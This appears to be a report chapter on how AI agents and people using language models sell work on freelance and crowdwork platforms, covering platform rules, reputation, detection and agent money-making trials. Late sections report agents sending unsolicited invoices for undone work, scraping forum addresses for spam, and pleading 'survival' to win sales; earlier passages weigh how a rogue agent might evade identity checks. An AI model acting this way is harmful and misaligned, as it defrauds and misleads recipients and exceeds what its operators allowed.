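In 2026 Upwork began to allow AI agents on its platform, starting with those that hire. Its chief executive, Hayden Brown, told Edgecliffe-Johnson (2026), in *Upwork’s CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers*, that clients' agents were trying to open accounts and post jobs they couldn't do themselves. She said there were few of them and they were bad at hiring, because they didn't understand the work well enough to describe it. Her account covers only buyers' agents that Upwork noticed, and includes no estimate of how many agents were selling services.

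In June, Upwork (2026) released a connector that let clients create job posts from inside Anthropic's Claude. By the end of that month it was also testing a broader connection based on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI tools use outside services. The terms of that test, effective from 30 June, sorted an agent's actions into three tiers, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026).

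| Tier | Examples | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Search jobs, view profiles | Nothing for each action |
| Draft and confirm | Submit a proposal, send a message, post a job | Confirm before the action takes effect |
| Binding | Sign a contract, move money | Log in to Upwork and do it there |

Any proposal or message the agent wrote for another user had to carry a label disclosing that an agent wrote it, and the account holder could not remove or hide the label. Because the label covered communications, a client would learn from it that an agent wrote the proposal, but not necessarily that an agent would do the work. The account holder was responsible for everything the agent did, including actions they had failed to confirm. A second *Change record* (2026) from ConductAtlas covers a revision, effective from 7 July, that renumbered the terms without changing their substance.

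Upwork (2026) opened the connection to every client and freelancer on 10 August, at no extra cost. A freelancer's agent can now find suitable jobs, draft a tailored proposal, retrieve messages from clients and submit finished work. A client's agent can post a job, shortlist freelancers, summarise their proposals and draft an offer. If both sides use agents, software could handle most of the correspondence about a job, though every connection still runs through an authenticated Upwork account.

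It is unclear from the announcement whether the three tiers remained after the test. A client quoted in it says he sees a preview of every action that changes anything and must explicitly confirm it, which suggests that at least the middle tier did. If so, the person's attention limits *B*, the number of proposals in the income formula. An agent could draft hundreds of proposals in an hour, but someone would have to approve each one, and Upwork's rules against spamming proposals would also apply.

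The official connection is a large practical improvement for a person who wants to sell an agent's work, because it replaces automation that could have made them lose their account. An agent can't use it without a person, because someone must first open and verify the account it connects to.

### Agents offered as sellers

Brown told Edgecliffe-Johnson that in 2025 Upwork also let clients use AI agents to do jobs on the platform. She said the agents did badly on their own, but completion rates rose by 70% or more when a human freelancer worked with them. She didn't give the starting rate. If agents alone had completed 10% of the jobs, a 70% increase would have raised the rate to only 17%. The trials also predate the big improvements on the Remote Labor Index. The finding that agents need human freelancers is plausible, but it also suits Upwork, which makes its money from those freelancers.

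Upwork planned to offer these human-and-agent pairs more widely. Brown said that clients were willing to pay for the agent's work and that developers were eager to participate because the platform would show them how their agents performed. She didn't say who would receive the agent's share of the payment or who would be responsible for its mistakes. Each pair does include a freelancer with an account, and the developer could be a second party.

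Fiverr tried a different approach in February 2025. According to CCStartup's *Fiverr now lets gig workers train AI on their own work* (2025), freelancers could train a model on their own work, set prices and sell what it generated, in categories such as voiceover, graphic design and copywriting. Customers could pay to download the output. This is close to automated selling, but the freelancer is still the seller and uses the model as a tool.

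Technology companies also run catalogues that list agents by name. Under IBM's *Catalog Listing Agreement*, a vendor offers its agents to IBM's customers, and whoever accepts the agreement for a company must have the authority to bind it. The customers are choosing software from a supplier rather than hiring a freelancer for one project. The seller is clearly a person or a company in all of these arrangements except perhaps Upwork's pairs, where the terms are unclear.

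### How much the barrier stops

These requirements are a serious obstacle to an agent acting alone. Better models won't remove it, because the agent would still not be a person. An agent that sold under a false name would risk losing its unpaid earnings whenever the platform repeated the identity check. The size of that risk depends on how often platforms detect false names, which can't be determined from their rules. The alternative is a market that doesn't require a name, and some of these pay in cryptocurrency.

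The same requirements barely affect an agent with a willing person behind it. That person has a passport, a taxpayer number and a bank account, and can pass every check honestly. Upwork then allows them to use an agent for most of the process. Fiverr expects them to put more of their own effort into the work, but its identity check doesn't measure that effort. In the ordinary case, where an operator sells an agent's labour, platform rules mostly determine how much the operator has to supervise the agent.

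A rogue agent with a human helper is in a weaker position than this suggests. The helper signs the contracts, owes the tax and receives the money in their own account. They could keep the money or stop confirming the agent's proposals, and no court would enforce an agreement between them and the agent.

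## Winning jobs without a reputation

*Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms* (Stanton and Thomas, 2025) notes that workers on online labour platforms greatly outnumber jobs at any given time, and cites an estimate of 160 million registered workers worldwide. An agent with a verified account and good work to offer still has to persuade a client to choose it, and it starts with no reviews.

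### How a client finds a freelancer

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) uses internal data from Freelancer.com, one of the largest freelancing platforms, and describes the hiring process there. A client posts a job with a budget range. Freelancers search the listings, which show the newest jobs first, and send a short written proposal with a price. The platform then ranks the proposals mostly by each freelancer's reputation and past performance on the site, ignoring the price and the text. The client reads down the list, may message a few freelancers, and hires one or nobody. When the job ends, the client and freelancer rate each other.

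A low place in the ranking is a serious handicap because clients don't read every proposal. Galdin and Silbert studied coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the average job attracted 63 proposals, and they estimate that the client considered about 17 of them. Roughly four in five proposals came from people who had already won work on the site.

The platform didn't allow publication of win rates, but the average number of proposals per job puts an upper limit on them. Each job went to at most one person, so the average proposal had at most a 1.6% chance of winning. Before ChatGPT, jobs attracted 29 proposals on average, so the limit was about 3.5%. Newcomers presumably do worse than average.

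Proposals can also cost money. Upwork charges for them in Connects. *Beliefs, Reputation, and Barriers to Entry in Online Labor Markets* (Ahmed, Tirmazee and Wu, 2025) studies a large platform that charges a fee for each application. It calculates that a typical newcomer would need about 200 applications, costing $290 in total (about $1.45 each), just to learn by trial and error how clients respond to different prices.

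### What a first review is worth

Newcomers face a cold start problem because they need reviews to get hired but can't earn any until someone hires them. The economist Amanda Pallais measured this problem in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (2014) by hiring newcomers herself on oDesk, a platform that later became Upwork. In 2010 she invited nearly 10,000 data-entry workers, most of whom had never had a job there, to apply for ten hours of work. Of those who applied, 3,767 asked for $3 an hour or less. She hired 952 of them at random and used the other 2,815 as a comparison group.

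Everyone she hired received a public rating from one to five, based on how well they had done. Half also received the usual vague comment. The other half received a detailed comment on their speed, accuracy and punctuality if their rating was at least four.

Getting one of these jobs roughly tripled inexperienced workers' earnings over the next two months. The review seems to have caused this rather than the job itself, since Pallais found no benefit while other clients could see only that she had hired someone, and workers' results improved as soon as their ratings became public. Detailed comments further raised the earnings of those who had done well but hurt those who had done badly.

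A single small job can therefore make a large difference, which is encouraging for a new agent. But Pallais hired people at random for work she didn't need, which ordinary clients have no reason to do. The workers' earnings also tripled from a very low base.

A first review can also do harm. Before the experiment, 83% of low-wage data-entry workers on oDesk had an average rating of at least four, so a poor rating stood out. A worker could remove it only by refunding the client. An agent that took jobs like those in the Remote Labor Index and met the standard on 41% of them would be more likely to start with a bad review than a good one. It would do better to start with the kinds of work it does most reliably.

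Workers on oDesk got most of their jobs from new clients rather than repeat ones. The average worker who had found any work had done 5.9 jobs for 4.7 different employers.

Some newcomers can use someone else's reputation to get work. On oDesk, an established freelancer could run an agency, and each member's profile showed the agency's average rating. Pallais cites earlier research by Stanton and Thomas, who found that agency members were much more likely to get a first job, but that this advantage disappeared once they had their own reviews. A person who sells an AI agent's work under their own long-standing profile doesn't have to start without a reputation.

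### Proposals after ChatGPT

A newcomer could once stand out by writing a good proposal. To measure how much this helped, Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score proposals on nine criteria, such as whether the writer had read the job description and understood the task. They gave the most weight to how well the proposal fitted that particular job.

Before ChatGPT, a proposal one standard deviation better than average improved the writer's chances as much as cutting the price by about $26. By mid-2024, the same advantage was equivalent to a cut of about $15. Tailoring a proposal used to take effort, and freelancers who made that effort were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. In April 2023, Freelancer.com introduced a tool that writes the proposal automatically. Proposals written with it scored 11.9 out of 18 on average, compared with 5.2 before ChatGPT. A high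 score no longer predicted a good result, so clients had less reason to care about it.

Writing relevant, fluent proposals would have been one of an agent's best advantages, because language models are very good at it, but now every competitor can use one.

Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which clients can't judge freelancers' ability from their proposals. Clients hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and average pay fell by 5%. A mediocre agent would gain a little in such a market, while an excellent one with no reviews would find it harder to prove its quality.

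### Reputation or price

If clients can't learn much from proposals, they can rely more on reputation or choose someone cheaper. The evidence is mixed on which of these they do.

*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) follows 49,610 Upwork freelancers through about 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. For each quarter, the study uses a statistical model to predict how much work a freelancer wins, based on four parts of their profile: self-description, credentials (education, past employment and portfolio), reputation on the platform, and hourly rate. It calculates how much each part contributes to the prediction, then compares fields where language models can speed up much of the work, such as translation, with fields where they can't.

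After ChatGPT's release, the combined contribution of everything except price fell by 7.8% in the most exposed fields relative to unexposed ones, while the contribution of price rose by 1.1%. The contribution of self-description fell by 2.8%, that of credentials by 2.4% and that of reputation by 2.9%. The changes were larger in the last four quarters, with a 10.1% fall for everything except price and a 1.8% rise for price.

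These percentages are hard to interpret. The contributions are defined to add up to predicted demand, and demand in the most exposed fields fell by about 7%, so some contributions had to fall. A profile also shows what kind of work someone does, so a slump in translation could reduce the measured contribution of translators' profiles even if clients valued experience as much as before.

Two further tests are more convincing. In the most exposed fields, the gap in demand between freelancers with strong and weak profiles narrowed by an extra 6.2%, and by 10.3% in the last four quarters. Demand also moved towards the cheaper half of freelancers. This shift was not statistically significant over the whole period, but it was in the last four quarters, when it reached 7.9%.

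On Freelancer.com, by contrast, reputation seems to have become more valuable. Galdin and Silbert found that a reputation score one standard deviation higher was worth as much as a price cut of about $28 before ChatGPT and about $46 by mid-2024. Clients' sensitivity to price barely changed. Reputation may matter more now because a client with 63 proposals and little to learn from their text relies more on the platform's ranking.

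Both results may be right. The Freelancer.com data end in July 2024 and cover only small coding jobs, while the effects on Upwork were strongest in 2025 and early 2026, when AI could do more of the work. But everyone in Siddiq and Zhang's sample had won at least one contract in 2022. Their results suggest that a better record now counts for less among people who already have a record. They don't suggest that clients have become willing to hire someone without one.

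### Bidding low

Ahmed and colleagues created four data-entry profiles, two for newcomers with no job history and two for veterans with an established one, and applied to 703 jobs with all four. Within each pair, one profile asked for the client's full budget and the other for 20% less. The newcomers received far fewer responses than the veterans. For both groups, a low price made clients more likely to review the application and reply, but it helped the newcomers more. Ahmed and colleagues estimate that a newcomer who always bids low would earn twice as much in the first year as one who always asks for the full budget.

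Only 17% of inexperienced applicants for data-entry jobs bid below the budget, and newcomers told the researchers they worried that a low price would signal poor quality. An agent could follow the research and bid below the budget, and it has no living costs to cover. But if many agents did so, a 20% discount would become normal and stop attracting attention.

The clients in this experiment also had no reason to think they were dealing with software. In Upwork's *AI Trends on the World's Work Marketplace*, an undated report on the company's own research, 66% of clients expressed high trust in work from freelancers who use AI tools, but only 26% trusted work delivered by AI alone. Upwork has an interest in this result, but an agent that says it works alone may still need to offer a larger discount than a human newcomer.

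### A simulated market of agents

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulated a freelance market in which all the sellers were AI agents. The main comparison involved eight language models and two simple programs with fixed strategies. In each of 100 rounds, the market offered 16 jobs, and each agent either bid for work or trained to improve a skill. An agent could win up to three jobs per round. In place of clients, a formula scored each bid on reputation and price, with somewhat more weight on reputation.

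| Agent | Market share | Average winning price, as a share of the budget | Win rate | Simulated earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.0% | 55% | 92.6% | $727 |
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 74% | 58.9% | $703 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.7% | 87% | 47.1% | $587 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.7% | 86% | 18.6% | $212 |

GPT-OSS-120B underbid everyone and had by far the highest win rate, but it earned only 3% more than GPT-5. Prices fell further when agents could see the winning prices from the previous round. Across several versions of the market, late winning bids averaged 61% of the budget when prices were public and 71% when they were secret. Agents also trained less when prices were public.

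Chiu and colleagues identified three abilities that helped agents win work: judging their own competitiveness, working out what rivals were doing, and planning several rounds ahead. They tested these by adding instructions for each ability to an agent's prompt. An agent with all three instructions won 18% of the market, compared with 7.5% for one with none. Instructions on self-assessment helped most, raising average market share from 10.2% to 14.8%. Real agents are weak at self-assessment, and tended to overrate their own work in the Center for AI Safety's tests.

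The simulation can't show how a real newcomer would fare, because it largely removes the problem of starting without a reputation. New agents begin with a rating based on the general level in the market, and after an agent trains or loses a bid, a benchmark test updates its reputation. An agent can therefore build a reputation without having a client. Computing is also free, so no agent loses money by bidding too low. Chiu and colleagues warn against treating the numbers as forecasts. The fall in prices when bids are public is more believable because, they note, researchers have seen the same thing on human platforms.

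### What a low price costs

Lowering the price of a job, *P* in the income formula, raises the win rate, *w*, but earns the agent less per job. Whether this is profitable depends heavily on the cost of computing. Suppose that clients accept 40% of an agent's work, the platform keeps 10% of the price and each proposal costs $1.45. The agent then needs the following win rates to break even.

| Inference cost per job | Price of $200 | Price of $160 |
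|---|---|---|
| $10 | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| $50 | 6.6% | 19.1% |

An agent that costs little to run can easily afford the 20% discount, but one that spends $50 on each job would have to win almost three times as many of its proposals to make up for it.

All four figures are above the 1.6% ceiling on the average win rate at Freelancer.com. The comparison is rough, because the proposal fee comes from a different study and a platform that charges for each application probably gets fewer applications. But it suggests that an agent that applied for everything would lose money on proposals alone, so it would have to pick jobs where its chances were well above average.

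The usual reason to accept low pay at first is that good reviews let a freelancer charge more later. The workers Pallais hired did ask for higher wages afterwards. An agent could do the same, unless the platform closed its account first. But Siddiq and Zhang's results suggest that clients in the most exposed fields are coming to care less about reputation. If so, an agent could enter those fields more easily but would find it harder to raise its prices later.

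## People who pass their paid work to language models

Most AI labour sold online today probably comes from people with verified accounts who take jobs and have a language model do some or all of the work. The best evidence comes from crowdwork, in which a platform offers thousands of workers small paid tasks, such as answering a survey or labelling data. Researchers buy much of this work and have a strong reason to check who did it, because survey answers from a model are not evidence about people.

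### The first estimates

For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk $1 each in June 2023 to summarise a medical abstract in about 100 words. They trained a classifier to distinguish human summaries from model-written ones, using human summaries from a 2019 study and summaries they had generated with ChatGPT. It was right 99% of the time in tests. It labelled 21 of the workers' 46 summaries (46%) as model-written, or 15 (33%) with a stricter threshold.

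The sample had only 44 workers, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two estimates range from 20% to 61%. The task also suited ChatGPT unusually well, since summarising is tedious for people and easy for a model. Keystroke records gave the result some support. Workers typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five as human.

A follow-up the next month used Prolific, a platform where researchers recruit people for studies. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) estimated that about a third of 168 workers used a model for the same task. They then tested deterrents on another 720 workers. The table gives the estimated share who used a model under some of the conditions.

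| Instruction | No obstacle | Text shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Direct request not to use a model | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Asking workers not to use models had little effect alone, as did making models harder to use, but doing both cut model use by more than 40%. Of 31 workers whose behaviour clearly showed that they had used a model, only 11 admitted it afterwards. The model-written summaries kept 40% of the abstract's essential keywords, compared with 31% for the human ones, so a buyer who only wanted a good summary would have lost nothing. These results are now out of date, because both the models and people's habits have changed a great deal since 2023.

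### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) observed model use directly by matching the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with records of 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. They then used a language model to label whether ChatGPT had contributed to an answer in each chat that overlapped with a submission. The model's labels matched a human judge's in 88 of 100 test cases.

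ChatGPT contributed to 1% of submissions, and the rate didn't rise over the three years. About 68% of the workers had used it at least once, but the top 5% accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Workers used it more on studies that were longer or better paid.

The true rate could be higher than 1% because the histories leave out other chatbots, which three-quarters of these workers also used. It could also be lower, because everyone in the group used ChatGPT at least weekly, which not all Prolific workers do.

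Surveys probably miss much of this use. When Sehgal and colleagues asked 2,500 other Prolific workers, 11% said they had ever used AI on a study, and a method that hid individual answers raised the estimate only to 14%. About 63% of these workers used ChatGPT at least weekly. If those users behaved like the 408 whose histories the researchers read, around 43% of the sample had used it on a study. That figure is probably too high, because the 408 were experienced workers with more opportunities to use it, but some survey respondents may well have forgotten a single use or not thought it worth counting.

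Studies of individual surveys find higher rates. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (2026) used keystroke data from 928 Prolific participants in mid-2025 and found that about 9% had submitted answers written by AI or by someone else, despite measures to deter them. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms that summer and suspected model use by 8% of 50 workers on Prolific and 84% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. Both studies asked people to write answers in their own words, the kind of task where a chatbot helps most, while the 1% figure covers every kind of study.

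About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants connected from closely related internet addresses, so a small number of people may have been behind many of the accounts. The Mechanical Turk figure therefore doesn't mean that five in six ordinary workers there use a model.

There is much less evidence about data labelling, in which workers sort or rate material used to train AI. According to Futurism, Mercor, which hires contractors for this work, told the Wall Street Journal that it had caught some of them using AI to rate the output of AI models, but the report includes no count. AI use is also harder to detect here because a rating has no writing style. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes a way to find unreliable labellers when nobody knows the right answers, but its test used a simulated crowd.

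### Help with an answer, or the whole job

Most surveys ask whether a worker uses AI, which covers everything from correcting a comma to handing over the entire task. *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024) reports that a third of online survey takers had used tools like ChatGPT to answer questions. That figure doesn't measure how much of the work the tools did.

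*Hybrid Panels* (2026) distinguished between delegating answers to AI and using it for minor language edits among about 1,200 Prolific workers. Only 6% said they used AI to write answers or choose between options, while about 21% said they used it just for minor language edits and 73% said they didn't use it at all. A yes-or-no question would have put AI use at 27%, more than four times the share who delegated answers.

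Chat histories also suggest that workers usually delegate only part of a study. In 40% of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found, the worker sent ChatGPT a single message. In the rest, the time between the first and last message was typically 29% of the time the worker spent on the study.

Submissions with no human involvement seem to be rare. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a 2026 study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies as probably not human, but 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. The researchers suspected that the flagged responses came from old-fashioned scripts rather than modern AI, because their quality was poor, while three chatbots that took the same survey outperformed people on nearly every measure. Prolific paid for the study and supplied the detector. The political scientist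 Sean Westwood, who had shown in 2025 that AI could complete surveys undetected, objected that outsiders can't check the detector.

Some agents also refuse this work. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin asked three commercial agents that operate a web browser to fill in their survey. Google's Gemini refused all 90 times. Anthropic's Claude completed 17 of 30 attempts at the ordinary version, but none of 30 when the survey asked for answers without AI. Perplexity's agent completed seven of its 30 attempts at the version that asked for no AI. When Claude finished a survey, it almost always correctly identified itself as the AI that had filled it in. These were consumer products with default settings, so an agent built to earn money could behave differently.

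### Detection and its mistakes

Buyers look for signs of model use in the text and in the worker's behavior while writing it. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers through crowdwork. Of these 100, 44 had noticed model-written responses. The two most common clues, each mentioned by 64% of the 44, were a style that sounded like AI and unusually fast completion. Speed may be a misleading clue, because the suspected model users in Xu and Malkin's survey took longer than the others (a median of about ten minutes against six), though the difference was not statistically significant.

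*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) defines a detector's false negative rate as the share of AI text that it classifies as human, and its false positive rate as the share of human text that it classifies as AI. Prolific offers researchers a check based on more than 15 kinds of behaviour, such as pasting text and switching between browser tabs. According to Prolific's *Authenticity checks*, the check has a false positive rate of 0.6%, and 98.7% of its flags are correct.

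The second number depends heavily on how common AI use is. If 1% of submissions are AI-assisted, then 10,000 submissions include 100 assisted ones and 9,900 honest ones. The check would wrongly flag about 59 of the honest ones, so even if it caught all 100 assisted ones, 37% of its flags would be mistakes. If 9% of submissions were assisted, about 6% of its flags would be mistakes. Prolific could have reached 98.7% only if AI wrote at least about 31% of its test answers. Researchers probably turn the check on mainly for studies with written answers, where AI use is more common, so the real share of mistaken flags may fall between 6% and 37%.

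Honest workers lose time and money when a check wrongly flags them. Prolific's *What are authenticity checks?* says that a temporary restriction can stop workers from taking studies and that Prolific's support team can't shorten it. It describes a flag as a signal for the researcher to review. If the researcher rejects a submission, the worker must write to the researcher and explain. The risk of a false flag is higher for some tasks and workers. Prolific's *How do I prevent AI-generated responses in my study?* warns that the check produces false flags when a task involves looking things up, and tells researchers not to use Prolific's separate bot check when participants need accessibility tools.

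Researchers differ widely in how they respond to workers' use of language models. Of the 44 in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had noticed it, 39% rejected submissions, 39% blocked workers, about 16% withheld payment and 30% took no action. Many of these decisions rested on a subjective impression of the writing.

Workers who use a model are rarely caught. According to Prolific's *Introducing authenticity checks*, the platform tells participants not to use AI unless a task instructs them to. But Sehgal and colleagues found that researchers approved 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions and 99.7% of unassisted ones. Sixty of the assisted submissions were for studies that explicitly banned AI, and researchers paid for all 60. About half of the assisted submissions included multiple-choice or other fixed-format answers, which Prolific's check for AI-written text doesn't cover.

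These approvals are better evidence that the researchers didn't notice the AI use, or didn't act on it, than that they were happy to buy AI's answers. In 55% of the assisted submissions, ChatGPT had answered a question about the worker's own attitudes, preferences or judgements. A researcher who asks for a person's opinion and gets a model's hasn't received what they paid for, so the payment isn't legitimate labour income, even though the platform records the work as accepted.

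### What freelancers do and what clients mind

A client who hires a freelancer usually wants a result, such as a working website or a clear report, so an AI contribution is less of a problem. It is also much more common. In the study by Hwang and colleagues, 79% of freelancers used AI in their work. Fiverr's surveys, cited in Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), put the share at 63% in 2024 and 76% in 2025. Neither source shows how many freelancers delegate whole jobs.

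Most clients in Hwang and colleagues' survey welcomed some use of AI, but they differed on how much. About 39% wanted freelancers to use it as much as possible, 23% for minor tasks only and 14% for major tasks. The minor and major categories cause confusion because clients and freelancers define them differently. Clients consistently counted generating ideas as a major task, but many freelancers considered it minor. Freelancers also inferred permission from the terms of a job. One saw an order for 500 spreadsheet tasks within days as a clear sign that AI was welcome.

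Of 41 freelancers interviewed, only five disclosed AI use openly from the start, and three never did. About 26% of clients expected freelancers to raise the subject, but only 9% of freelancers said they would. A client's ban on AI can discourage disclosure further, because some freelancers reasoned that telling the client would only confirm that they had broken the rule.

None of the freelancers described a direct conflict with a client over AI. They knew that a client might end the contract or demand a refund, and most expected to accept the loss because they doubted the platform would take their side. But clients can't object if they never learn that a model did the work, so the lack of conflict is poor evidence that they don't mind.

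### Who keeps the savings

When a model speeds up a job, the account holder benefits first, but how much they keep depends on how they charge. Huxiu describes an Upwork example, the marketing consultant Marcus Grimm, who used AI to go from about four clients to eight. Each client now takes five hours a week instead of ten, and he raised his hourly rate by 20% for some new clients. He still works about 40 hours a week, so if he bills by the hour, his income has risen by at most 20% and his clients have received most of the savings. If he charged each client the same fixed price as before, his income would have doubled.

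An agent selling its work alone would compete with people who pass their paid work to language models, since they can rent the same model and already have reviews. It would also need an account, and Prolific and Upwork both have identity checks that an agent can't pass without a human present.

The agent's main advantage is that it doesn't have to pay anyone for their time, but a person's time can be worth paying for. Suppose a job pays $200, the platform keeps 10%, the computing costs $50 and clients accept 40% of what the model produces. The agent earns an average of $22 per job. If a person using the same model corrects the work before delivery and raises the acceptance rate to 80%, they earn an average of $94 per job, or $47 an hour if the correction takes two hours.

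Clients seem to value having a person check the model's work. According to Huxiu, Upwork found that jobs repairing or finishing AI output grew by 70% in a year. On simpler work, where the model's first attempt is nearly always good enough, the person adds little beyond an account and its reputation. If an agent could get its own account, it could undercut them on this work, but so could anyone else willing to accept a smaller margin.

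## What happened when agents were told to earn money

Several companies and hobbyists have run experiments in which agents had to find buyers themselves, instead of being given projects by a benchmark or clients by a human freelancer. Most of the agents earned nothing. The most successful group took in $207 and spent $4,999 on computing.

### Seven models with $300 each

The most detailed account is Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). The company set up seven agents, each running on a different model, and told them, "Make as much money as you can, starting now." Each agent had 72 hours, its own computer, web-browsing tools, an email address, a bank account holding $300 and an account with the payment company Stripe. Because the accounts were provided, the agents did not have to pass the usual identity checks.

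The seven agents sent 2,797 emails and found no customers. The only payment was $5 that the agent running on Grok 4.5 paid itself. The agents spent about $360 of their combined $2,100. Running their models cost roughly another $2,800, which did not come out of their bank accounts. If it had, the average agent would have used up its $300 in about two days.

The services they offered were plausible. The agent running on Qwen 3.8 created CodeProbe, which checked public software projects for problems, and emailed free reports to the projects' owners. When email providers limited its messages, it used Stripe to send strangers 50 invoices, totaling $12,350, for in-depth audits that they hadn't ordered and it hadn't done. The invoices ranged from $49 to $599. Its recorded reasoning includes the question of whether this was too aggressive, and the conclusion that an invoice was a legitimate way to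 follow up a free audit. Grok 4.5 also turned to invoices after reaching its email limit, and sent $81 worth. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents when it found out, and cancelled the invoices.

If a careless recipient had paid, the trial would have recorded revenue closer to fraud proceeds than to earnings from legitimate work.

Grok 4.5 ran a business rewriting CVs. It collected about 780 email addresses from job-seeker threads on the technology forum Hacker News, including 373 from a single thread. One recipient complained publicly of getting about three emails a day. GPT-5.6 Sol offered to repair a company's web page within 48 hours, but its first 20 messages got no replies. Almost every agent spent most of its time asleep, and the one running on Meta's Muse slept for more than 40 hours in a row.

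A developer posted that he had found CodeProbe's audit useful, which is one small sign that the work had some value, but he wrote the post in exchange for a free audit.

The trial is a poor test of whether people would buy these services, because so few people saw them. The agents' advertisements appeared 76 times, and their websites had 11 genuine visitors. Even if one visitor in 20 bought something, 11 visitors would produce no sales more than half the time.

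The trial is better evidence about unsolicited email. It cost about $3,160 including inference, or $1.13 per email. At CodeProbe's lowest invoice price of $49, the agents would have needed about 65 sales to cover that cost, or one for every 43 emails.

### Companies staffed by agents

Other accounts come from people who organised groups of agents as companies and reported their own results. Bottleneck Labs published full logs that others can check, so its results deserve more trust than most of these accounts.

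Mark's *I Ran a Company with 11 AI Agents for 30 Days* describes a company with Claude Opus 4.6 as its chief executive. The company aimed to earn only 200 Australian dollars, without spending on advertising. The agents completed 896 tasks, built eight products and published more than 190 social media posts, but sold nothing. The anonymous *Case File #0781* also reports no sales, in a trial where 14 agents built at least 13 products. That trial, the closest of all these to a rogue agent's situation, tested whether an anonymous company could earn revenue with no human involved in daily decisions.

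Two groups did make sales. The newsletter *$4,999 spent. $207 earned. 7 products. The Day 30 Report is live* covers 11 agents that earned about four cents for every dollar spent on computing. It reports that their spending fell from 121 times their revenue to 19 times, but the totals in its title give a ratio of about 24, so the figure of 19 may cover only a recent period. After nine days, Operation Talon had earned $29 in revenue and spent about $200 on a Claude subscription.

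Two agents working alone had earned nothing when they reported. In *I'm Running 20 Businesses With AI*, Vasquez MyGuy, which claims to be an agent, sent 53 unsolicited emails in its first week and got no replies. Running Unattended had 24 visitors and no sales by the end of its second day. According to its log, another AI had been selling similar kits for about 200 days and still reported no revenue.

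| Trial | Agents | Time | Revenue | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck Labs | 7, each on a different model | 72 hours | $0 | Supplied accounts and money, stopped two agents |
| Mark | Up to 11, on Claude and Qwen models | 30 days | $0 | Set the target |
| *Case File #0781* | 14 | 781 work cycles | $0 | None in daily decisions |
| Day 30 Report | 11 | 30 days, 10 of them active | $207 | One person set the direction |
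| Operation Talon | 5, on Claude | 9 days | $29 | Wrote no code and contacted no customers |
| Running Unattended | 1 | 2 days | $0 | Opened accounts and supplied $100 |

Published accounts are a skewed sample because losing money with a team of AI agents makes a good story, while someone whose agent earns a steady profit has a reason to keep the method private. These trials show that agents set up this way have difficulty earning money, but there could be profitable agents that nobody has written about.

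### Pip and the iLands agents

The best-known sales came from iLands, a platform where people create agents with names, personalities and long-term memories. According to PawLogic's July 2026 announcement, *iLands launches*, an agent spends tokens, the platform's credit, whenever it reasons, communicates or uses a tool. If its balance runs out, it goes dormant but keeps its memory, and it can restart when someone adds tokens.

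In September an agent called Pip, then about 12 days old, emailed Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Cambridge who studies AI. According to the Czech site Smartmania, Pip asked for small paid jobs and offered portraits, voice recordings and web research. It said it had enough tokens for about two and a half months. Shevlin published the email, and it spread widely. He told Sky News that he found it strange but charming.

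The Romanian site a1.ro reports that, by iLands' account, Pip had earned $70 within 48 hours and was owed another $56. One client paid $20 for a web page. The other $50 was for a text about Pip's experience as an AI agent, and Smartmania identifies the buyer as Shevlin, the person Pip had first written to. Most of the $70 therefore came from an essay that was interesting mainly because an AI had written it.

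Both payments count as legitimate labour income, since Pip did the work and the clients wanted it. But the money came through publicity, and few other agents are likely to get the same attention. In *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, told Koebler (2026) that he had received about 40 emails from iLands agents in a week. Most of them asked for donations or paid work. Mint's *AI bots are flooding researchers with requests for data, money and collaboration* (2026) relays a later report in Nature in which he put the number at more than 50. Sebo studies AI consciousness, so he should be one of the people most receptive to such emails. But he decided not to answer, partly because there were so many, according to Inc. Russia, which also relays the Nature report.

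Many of the offers had little to do with what the recipient needed. Those Koebler lists include describing street-view images and explaining what an AI agent is. In Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), the freelance writer Ernie Smith says that within three days he received over a dozen offers to do his research, typically for about $25. He was angry that software was competing for work he needed himself.

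Some agents appealed to pity. One offered the AI researcher Toby Walsh a portrait for $20 and told him the money would help it survive. According to menow.fr's *À court de tokens, des intelligences artificielles commencent à demander du travail*, another used an AI-generated picture of a child. If someone buys a portrait out of pity, part of the payment is a gift. The appeal to survival is misleading, because an agent that runs out of tokens is only suspended.

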